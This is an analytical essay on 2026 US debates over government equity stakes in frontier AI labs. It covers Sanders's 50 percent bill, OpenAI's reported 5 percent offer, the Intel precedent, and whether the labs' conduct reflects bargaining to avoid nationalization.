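Fortune (2026) reported that on 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand over half of their stock. Altman asked for a meeting and spent nearly an hour in Sanders's office. In *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership*, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that Altman said he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies and offered to campaign for the general idea, but could not support 50 percent. Sanders wanted a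 share large enough to give the public power over decisions, and the two did not agree.

On 5 June, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the AI companies, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He said one advantage was that people would like AI better. The article adds that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) emphasizes that Trump was talking about voluntary stakes, whereas Sanders proposed a compulsory tax. Trump played down the difference, saying that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics.

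Most of the industry was less keen than Altman. Trump's remarks surprised some of the leading companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). Trump had expected executives to visit the White House the following week, but Mueller found on 17 June that no meeting had materialised and that executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coolly. One AI lobbyist doubted that any company, including those that had praised the idea, would make a real effort to bring it about.

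Mueller also describes two designs under discussion in the cabinet. Lutnick preferred something like a sovereign wealth fund, which would let officials control the shares and any votes they carried. Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. This would spread ownership over millions of families, who could hardly act together as shareholders. But Trump Accounts may hold only funds that track broad indexes of American stocks, so Congress would probably have to change the law or someone would have to sell the shares first.

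In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Altman's condition was that every leading American lab contribute the same percentage. The shares would go into a vehicle modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

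The report appeared six days after OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Altman had first raised the idea of a government shareholding more than a year earlier, before officials were controlling any releases, so the idea did not begin as a way to get permission for them. The pressure might still explain why talks became more active in 2026, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

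Anthropic apparently stayed out of equity talks with the administration. A source told NOTUS this, and in July a Reuters source said the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*. Anthropic did not oppose sharing AI profits with the public, and in a June policy paper it had supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts". These would give people investments before AI affects their incomes, with priority for those whose jobs were most exposed. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies without any lab negotiating its own ownership with the president.

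### Votes, board seats and the need for Congress

No published account of the talks settles whether the government's shares in OpenAI would carry votes or a board seat. The Next Web (2026) lists the voting rights, who would hold the shares and the legal procedure among the open questions. It also notes that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the company and keeps legal control of it. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government a 5 percent stake, the foundation's holding would fall only to 24.7 percent. Even with votes, that stake would give officials little power over who runs the company unless OpenAI changed the foundation's special rights.

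The Intel deal shows how an agreement could limit the government's role as a shareholder. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business. That right makes one strategic decision expensive for Intel without the government casting a vote. A similar clause could discourage OpenAI from moving data centers abroad or selling a division, even if the government's shares were non-voting.

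Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the government to have direct control. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* explains that the president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation. The commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. American Action Forum's critical analysis, *An End to AI Competition*, notes that the commission would also choose people to sit on each company's board. In a Senate speech available from GovInfo, Sanders said this would mean "equal representation".

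| | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 percent of each leading lab | 50 percent of each large AI company |
| Method | Voluntary gift | One-time tax, which companies pay in stock |
| Votes | Unsettled | A public commission votes the shares |
| Board seats | Unsettled | Equal representation |
| Companies with other businesses | Unclear | They must separate their AI business from the rest |

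Exactly half the votes would let the commission block a decision but not force one through. That falls short of nationalization in the strict sense, but a lab that could do nothing without the commission's consent would no longer be privately run. Calling the transfer a tax would matter in court because the government does not have to compensate people for taxes. The companies would surely argue that seizing half their stock is a taking.

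Sanders's office says if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. That is true only in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares. A fund that owned half of a company would bear half of any fall in the company's value, and payments to the public would presumably shrink.

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales and has little chance of becoming law while Republicans control Congress. Democrats have since won the House, but Trump would still have to sign the bill. Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser by then, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, 2026).

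OpenAI's smaller offer would probably need Congress too. The administration could get its Intel shares without a new law because Congress had already funded the CHIPS Act grants it converted, but the labs have no such grants. A company could donate shares, but the Constitution bars the Treasury from paying out money that Congress has not appropriated, so the president alone could not order a federal fund to pay citizens dividends. Republican senators Cynthia Lummis and John Kennedy had expressed doubts in June.

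By early December 2026 no lab had announced an agreement to give the government shares, and Congress had not created a fund to hold them. The September accord between Trump and six technology companies covered safety controls but did not address ownership.

### What a 5 percent gift would achieve for a lab

A company that expects demands for public ownership has good reasons to donate a small stake. It can propose the size, ask that the shares be non-voting and settle the matter before it lists on the stock market, while it still has few shareholders to persuade. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially for public offerings. Altman's condition that all labs contribute also keeps OpenAI's rivals from benefiting from the public goodwill its donation creates without donating themselves.

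Giving away shares can make financial sense for OpenAI's owners even if Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass. If they thought there was a 10 percent chance of losing half the company, their expected loss would be 5 percent of the company, the same as the reported offer. They would break even if the gift eliminated that risk. If it only reduced the risk, they would have to think the chance was higher than 10 percent to justify the gift on the same basis. Losing control would also hurt them more than the share price suggests, which strengthens the case for a gift.

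A 5 percent stake probably would not satisfy the people who want public ownership. Sanders's fund would hold an estimated $7 trillion in stock and pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. At the same payout rate, 5 percent of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, would yield about $6 a person. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5 percent of its stock, the payment would be about $100. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NOTUS that the country should not accept "tip money" and should take as much as 50 percent.

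Even $6 may be optimistic in the near term. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller he did not expect normal dividends from the labs for a very long time, because they spend what they earn. The fund could sell shares to raise cash, but then it would own less of the companies each year. Taxing AI profits would raise money more directly once there were profits, without making the government a part owner.

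"The same percentage" also means different things at different companies. Five percent of OpenAI is a share of an AI business, but five percent of Google's parent company also includes search advertising and YouTube, and xAI belongs to a company that launches rockets. Sanders would make such companies split off their AI businesses, which would be far more disruptive than giving away the shares. Unless this problem is resolved, Google and Meta have good reason to refuse, and their refusal would let OpenAI withdraw and still say it had made the offer.

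### Conflict of interest, favoritism and creeping control

A government that owns part of a lab might hesitate to enforce safety rules that would reduce the value of its shares. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, made this argument to NOTUS, and Axios applied it to decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The strength of this incentive depends on who holds the shares. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, a 5 percent federal stake would lose $500 million, which is trivial compared with the federal budget. But if the shares were held in the accounts of millions of children, their parents would see the loss and complain to politicians.

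A government's financial interest in an industry does not always determine its policy. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog essay that opposes the offer, points out that Britain collects large taxes on fossil fuels but still promotes electric cars, and that governments tax cigarettes but also tightly control them. These are fair counterexamples, though tobacco controls came only after decades of evidence of harm. Officials deciding whether to delay a new AI model have a few weeks and much weaker evidence.

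The Intel stake gives some reason for concern about oversight. When the government became a shareholder, it gave up its rights to reclaim money or share in profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, although other chip stocks had also risen sharply. The gain may make officials keener on further stakes, but it is weak evidence of how they would regulate a company in which the government owns shares.

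Public disclosure is also weak. Fortune found that the government's stakes in privately held companies do not appear in filings with the securities regulator. OpenAI would have to disclose a federal stake when it listed its shares, but a deal before then could stay largely secret, as the framework for reviewing new models has.

Favoritism worries free-market groups and smaller companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, which favors limited government, told NOTUS that the government was picking "preferred companies". David Sherman of io.net, a small cloud provider, told Axios that a stake would amount to a government stamp of approval for one AI company. Altman's plan to include every leading lab partly addresses this concern, since the government would have no reason to prefer OpenAI to Google if it owned the same fraction of both. But the government would still gain from keeping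 out start-ups and free open models that reduce the leading labs' profits. Labs could appeal to that interest whenever a rule threatened their position.

One fear about a 5 percent government stake is that it would lead to larger ones and gradually to government control. Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive about two weeks before the Intel deal, and afterward said he hoped for many more deals like it. AMD and Nvidia agreed to pay 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses. Mueller suggests that the export controls on Anthropic could likewise become a step toward federal equity if Trump decided to press companies instead of persuading them. A lab that had already accepted the principle of public ownership would find it harder to object to a larger share.

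The shares would probably add little to officials' power over a lab. In June 2026 the government took two Anthropic models off the market and chose OpenAI's early customers without owning any part of either company. Non-voting shares would not have added to officials' powers or given OpenAI a right to refuse.

A federal stake could matter more if a lab were close to failure. Sacks could rule out a bailout in November 2025 partly because the government had no money in OpenAI. If a public fund or children's accounts held shares, a collapse would hurt voters directly, and officials would find it much harder to let the company fail. NOTUS raised this concern in its first report on the talks. OpenAI could get something close to the backstop it said it did not want, even if no agency issued a guarantee or recorded its expected cost.

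## Whether the record shows bargaining or ordinary lobbying

OpenAI may have several motives for discussing giving the government a 5 percent stake. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby repeats Altman's explanation that Americans should share in AI's gains. He also suggests that OpenAI may want to win over the public or officials, make friends with Trump or secure government contracts. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) adds that a stake could head off a backlash against the industry.

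The labs' other offers are just as open to interpretation, and no single explanation fits every company. OpenAI bargained most openly, although it rarely withdrew what it had offered when the government refused. Anthropic's most expensive decisions can be explained by conviction at least as well as by bargaining, and Google and Meta mostly lobbied as other large companies do.

### Simpler explanations

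The labs need money, and the government is a large customer. Schneier argues that OpenAI and Anthropic began as alternatives to unrestrained corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. This explains the $1 subscriptions and the requests for faster clearances. But the direct sums were small. The Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI was capped at $200 million, about 1 percent of the $20 billion in annualized revenue that Altman expected by year's end. Electricity and permits mattered far more to the labs' income than defense work.

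Revenue is also a poor explanation for why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms or kept Mythos from general release. Amodei said in *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, that holding the model back had "hurt us enormously commercially". The interviewer pointed out that some people considered it good marketing. Amodei also admitted that such caution is very hard for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic's commercial success may have allowed it to absorb the loss.

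The labs may believe their own arguments about national security. Their sincerity is easier to believe when acting on those beliefs hurts them, as it did Anthropic in February 2026, than when it saves them money. Just Security notes that OpenAI called fair use, the copyright rule under which it trains on other people's work without paying, a "matter of national security".

The beliefs of a lab's staff can also matter. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their bosses not to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. An executive who fears losing researchers has a reason to take such a letter seriously even without agreeing with it.

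The change of president explains some of OpenAI's behavior. In a review for ARI, Robusto points out that the Economic Blueprint repeatedly used the word "freedom", including "freedom for developers". But Robusto and a colleague had already listed the labs' retreat from supporting regulation among the year's main trends in December 2024, so the retreat probably began before the election. The new administration explains OpenAI's vocabulary better than it explains the exchange OpenAI proposed, which OpenAI could have offered to either party. Nor does it explain the position of Anthropic, which by June 2026 wanted binding rules that Trump had declined to impose.

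Critics often describe the labs' lobbying as attempted regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the labs use the race with China to win unconditional government support and to make any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic. It also doubts that promoting national monopolies makes a country more competitive.

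Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted nearly the opposite accusation against Anthropic, that it wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Regulatory capture can explain requests for more regulation as well as for less, so the details of a proposal matter more than which of the two it requests. Anthropic's proposed testing rule would apply only to models above a certain amount of computing power, which would spare most start-ups. But a well-funded newcomer nearing the frontier would have to pass the same tests as Anthropic, with less experience of them. This makes the accusation reasonable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the rule for that reason.

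### What Altman and Amodei have said about nationalization

The bargaining explanation only works if lab leaders thought a larger state role was likely. Altman said so publicly on 17 October 2025, in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He called the federal government "the insurer of last resort" for anything that becomes large enough, though he did not want it to write OpenAI's insurance policies.

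Cowen then asked how OpenAI was planning for a world in which the government takes shares in companies, as it had with Intel. Altman replied that he could "totally see" the government getting more involved and having strong opinions about AI companies, but added, "We don't live our lives that way." He said OpenAI just tried to work with capitalism as it was.

Altman was denying that OpenAI planned around state ownership, which, taken at face value, is good evidence against the bargaining explanation. But according to NOTUS's sources, he had pitched government ownership to Trump earlier that year. He may have seen the pitch as unrelated to Cowen's question, or he may not have wanted to discuss it on stage. Either way, lab leaders' public statements are weak evidence of what they are negotiating in private.

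Three weeks later he suggested that governments build and own data centers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). This might have brought OpenAI another customer, because governments would need models to run in them.

Altman made his most direct remarks on nationalization in a question session on X soon after OpenAI signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon. Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He said he had thought about the government taking over such work, but it didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". He also called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important", and said he sensed the threat of nationalization behind many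 of the questions.

In the same session, a developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. Katherine Mulligan, who headed the company's national security partnerships, said no. Her reason was: "We control which models we deploy." About four months later, OpenAI let officials approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. Mulligan was right that no contract required this, but OpenAI had less control in practice than she suggested.

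Amodei has been more consistent. In November 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, according to Rogelberg (2025). In the Bloomberg interview, released on 10 June 2026, Emily Chang asked why the government would let a private company control something so powerful. He called it a serious question and said he shared the concern, but added, "I don't think the government should outright take us over."

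His reasoning was that the government had built or started earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons, the internet and GPS, but was coming late to AI. He called this "a dangerous and unstable situation" that he would not have chosen. "I'm scared of companies having it, but I'm also scared of government having it," he said. He wanted required testing before release as a middle course.

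Amodei returned to the subject in September. Rupar (2026) quotes him calling it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and saying that "the government and the public needs to have a stake". He seems to have meant a say in how companies develop AI, rather than shares like those OpenAI was discussing, because he went on to say that this was why Anthropic had supported regulation. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, similarly reports that he preferred joint governance to government control alone.

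Other executives were blunter. Fortune quotes Alex Karp, who runs the military software supplier Palantir, as saying in June 2026 that he had spent six months telling technology leaders "we're going to be nationalized". In March he had warned that an industry that took people's office jobs and refused to help the military would bring nationalization on itself, and Elon Musk replied, "Good point." Karp profits when AI companies work with the Pentagon, so he has an interest in frightening those that hesitate. Still, his conversations show that the labs' leaders were hearing this warning by the end of 2025.

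The journalist Casey Newton came close to the bargaining explanation on the podcast *Hard Fork*. He thought that if OpenAI could reach an agreement with some protections for Americans, and other companies signed on, it would "release the pressure on the industry overall". That is a plausible reason for a company to settle, but it is Newton's inference rather than something Altman said.

### Did the labs bring the threat on themselves?

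David Sacks blamed the labs' leaders for the growing interest in public ownership. On 5 June 2026, in a post on X that Ma quotes, he wrote that Altman and Amodei had started to back away from their predictions of massive job losses, "but the damage to public trust is done". He said he could "almost support" Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of each company, calling it a "stupidity tax" because executives had spent years advertising AI's dangers without explaining its benefits.

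Sacks did not support the plan. He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way, and that a government AI could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He expected conservatives to be among its targets.

If Sacks is right about the cause, the labs' warnings were a poor bargaining tactic. A company trying to keep the state at a distance should play down its product's dangers. Anthropic emphasized the dangers of Mythos, and officials began controlling releases within months. This makes it more likely that Amodei meant what he said. Sacks also overstated the retreat, at least in Amodei's case. In the interview released five days later, Amodei said he was "still pretty concerned" about AI eliminating half of entry-level office jobs.

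Amodei answers this kind of criticism by saying that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that better marketing would not help. Both men could be partly right. Executives' frightening claims probably did make Sanders's bill more popular, but more optimistic claims were unlikely to reassure the voters most worried about losing their jobs.

Adam Thierer opposes nationalizing AI companies, even when the companies themselves suggest it. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rejects both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns companies outright, and "soft" nationalization, which includes equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many companies try, while a government that co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies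 and technical approaches to support. He would address public concerns through broad taxes or generally applicable regulation.

Thierer's argument bears on whether an early deal is wise. He thinks all these proposals rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. A lab that donates 5 percent of its equity to avoid losing 50 percent has accepted that premise and can afterward dispute only the size of the share. This is a strong objection to offering equity but a much weaker one to testing agreements, which don't require the government to pick winners.

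### What the companies asked for, and what they left out

The AI Action Plan submissions of March 2025 are best for comparing the companies because they all responded to the same call for submissions. In the rows for Meta and the companies below it, a dash means that accounts of the company's submission don't mention the request in that column.

| Company | Relief from state laws | Federal testing | Federal purchasing | Power and finance | Other main requests |
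|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Voluntary | Faster approval, direct sales | Both | Fair use for training data |
| Anthropic | No | Yes, and compulsory if evidence of risk justified it | Much wider use of AI | Power | Action against chip smuggling to China |
| Google | Yes | Joint protocols | Fewer duplicate rules | Power | Less liability for customers' misuse, fair use, easier hiring of foreign experts |
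| Meta | Complained of fragmented rules | Only through the Frontier Model Forum | – | – | Fair use by executive order, no export controls on open models |
| Amazon | – | Voluntary, through the Forum | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | Voluntary, through the Forum | – | – | – |
| IBM | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Uber | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes | – | – | – | – |

Companies in any regulated industry might want most of what these requests seek. Relief from state laws is the most common request, and only Anthropic asked for a compulsory duty.

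The main proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not include protection from a takeover, compensation if the government seized a lab's assets, or limits on the Defense Production Act. Just Security did not list such requests among the themes it found across the submissions either. The official docket at NITRD has 10,068 responses, so another respondent may well have made one. OpenAI encouraged officials to use the act to speed up the supply of equipment for data centers, which suggests that it did not greatly fear the act.

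The labs' silence about nationalization in their submissions is only weak evidence against bargaining. The government might publish the submissions, so a lab that asked for protection from a takeover would have suggested the idea and alarmed its investors. Labs also had less reason to ask because the Constitution already required compensation. A lab worried about nationalization would probably have written much the same thing as one that had never thought about it. The silence does count against a simple version of bargaining, in which the labs openly offered to cooperate in return for a promise not to nationalize them.

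### The five predictions

If the labs were bargaining, we would expect them to tie their offers to their requests and to cooperate less when the government refused. OpenAI did tie them together when it proposed testing in exchange for preemption, and again when it made its offer of a 5 percent stake depend on its rivals giving the same. But the prediction is not met, because the labs did not visibly cut back their cooperation. They kept sending models to CAISI after the Senate rejected preemption, and three more companies signed testing agreements in May 2026. Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon's terms, but declining a contract is ordinary commercial behavior.

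If labs are bargaining, their offers should also grow when officials threaten their ownership or control, even with no contract or bill in prospect. The timing of OpenAI's offers fits this pattern but doesn't settle the question. Its public wealth fund proposal came about six weeks after Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, and reports of the 5 percent stake followed Sanders's bill and the June controls on new models. But Altman first raised the idea in early 2025, when nobody was threatening him, and by mid-2026 OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to lobby, including a bill to worry about, a model waiting for release and a stock market listing ahead.

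In July Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration before going ahead with a release (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He didn't say what they were. Technical fixes would have little to do with the state's role in the company, but giving officials a lasting say over OpenAI's customers would be a large concession. Anthropic's behavior fits the prediction poorly. It faced the most direct threats of any lab, yet it kept both of its limits on military use. Accounts differ on whether it discussed giving the government shares. The R Street Institute cites reports of preliminary talks with companies including Anthropic, but sources told NOTUS and Reuters that Anthropic had held none.

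The bargaining explanation also predicts that labs will give up money or speed for terms that a later administration can't easily undo. Anthropic's conduct fits this prediction and OpenAI's doesn't. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Amodei called for a law under which outside experts would test the most capable models and the government could block dangerous ones. Such a law would slow Anthropic's own releases. Amodei also wanted the blocking power confined to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The company said it would put substantial money behind its proposals.

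Amodei also asked for laws against the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and against using purchased personal data for bulk surveillance. These laws would cover part of what Anthropic had failed to keep in its Pentagon contract. A statute would bind every supplier and every later defense secretary, so it makes sense to want one after losing a contract dispute. OpenAI had also asked Congress for a durable rule, but it wasn't willing to give up money or speed to get one.

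The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Amodei had already published his request for safeguards, so the request wasn't a reaction to that order. He had, however, seen in February how officials could treat a company that displeased them.

The record mostly fits the prediction that a lab's terms depend on how easily the government can replace it. Sacks rejected a bailout for OpenAI by pointing to its competitors. Anthropic lost its place on the military's classified networks as other companies signed up. But White House officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic in April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon had labeled the company a security risk, because no one else had an equivalent. Political connections explain less, since Greg Brockman's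 donations did not prevent restrictions on OpenAI's release.

The main exception is Hegseth's ultimatum, which he delivered while Claude was still the only model on the classified networks. He may have known that OpenAI was close to signing, since OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the deadline. Even where this prediction holds, it proves only that the labs had bargaining power. Sellers of a scarce product get better terms in any market, whether or not they are trying to avoid a takeover.

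Finally, a lab that is bargaining can be expected to make some offers that bring in no business and give up some control. OpenAI's offer of a stake would qualify if the shares carried votes, which is unsettled. The testing agreements don't qualify, because the labs remained free to release what they liked. Neither does the September accord, because it left enforcement to the companies. Amodei's proposal does qualify, because it would let a regulator block or reverse a release, and what to release is one of the most important decisions a lab makes.

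It is also the closest that any lab has come to openly choosing the form of state involvement. Amodei complained in the Bloomberg interview that some people in Silicon Valley had gone from opposing even transparency rules to saying "the government should grab it all". He wanted something in between, with published rules and the government as a regulator rather than an owner. A company that expected the state to step in and hoped to keep its independence would ask for this, but so would one that sincerely thought its products were becoming dangerous. Anthropic had been asking for government testing since March 2025, well before anyone threatened it.
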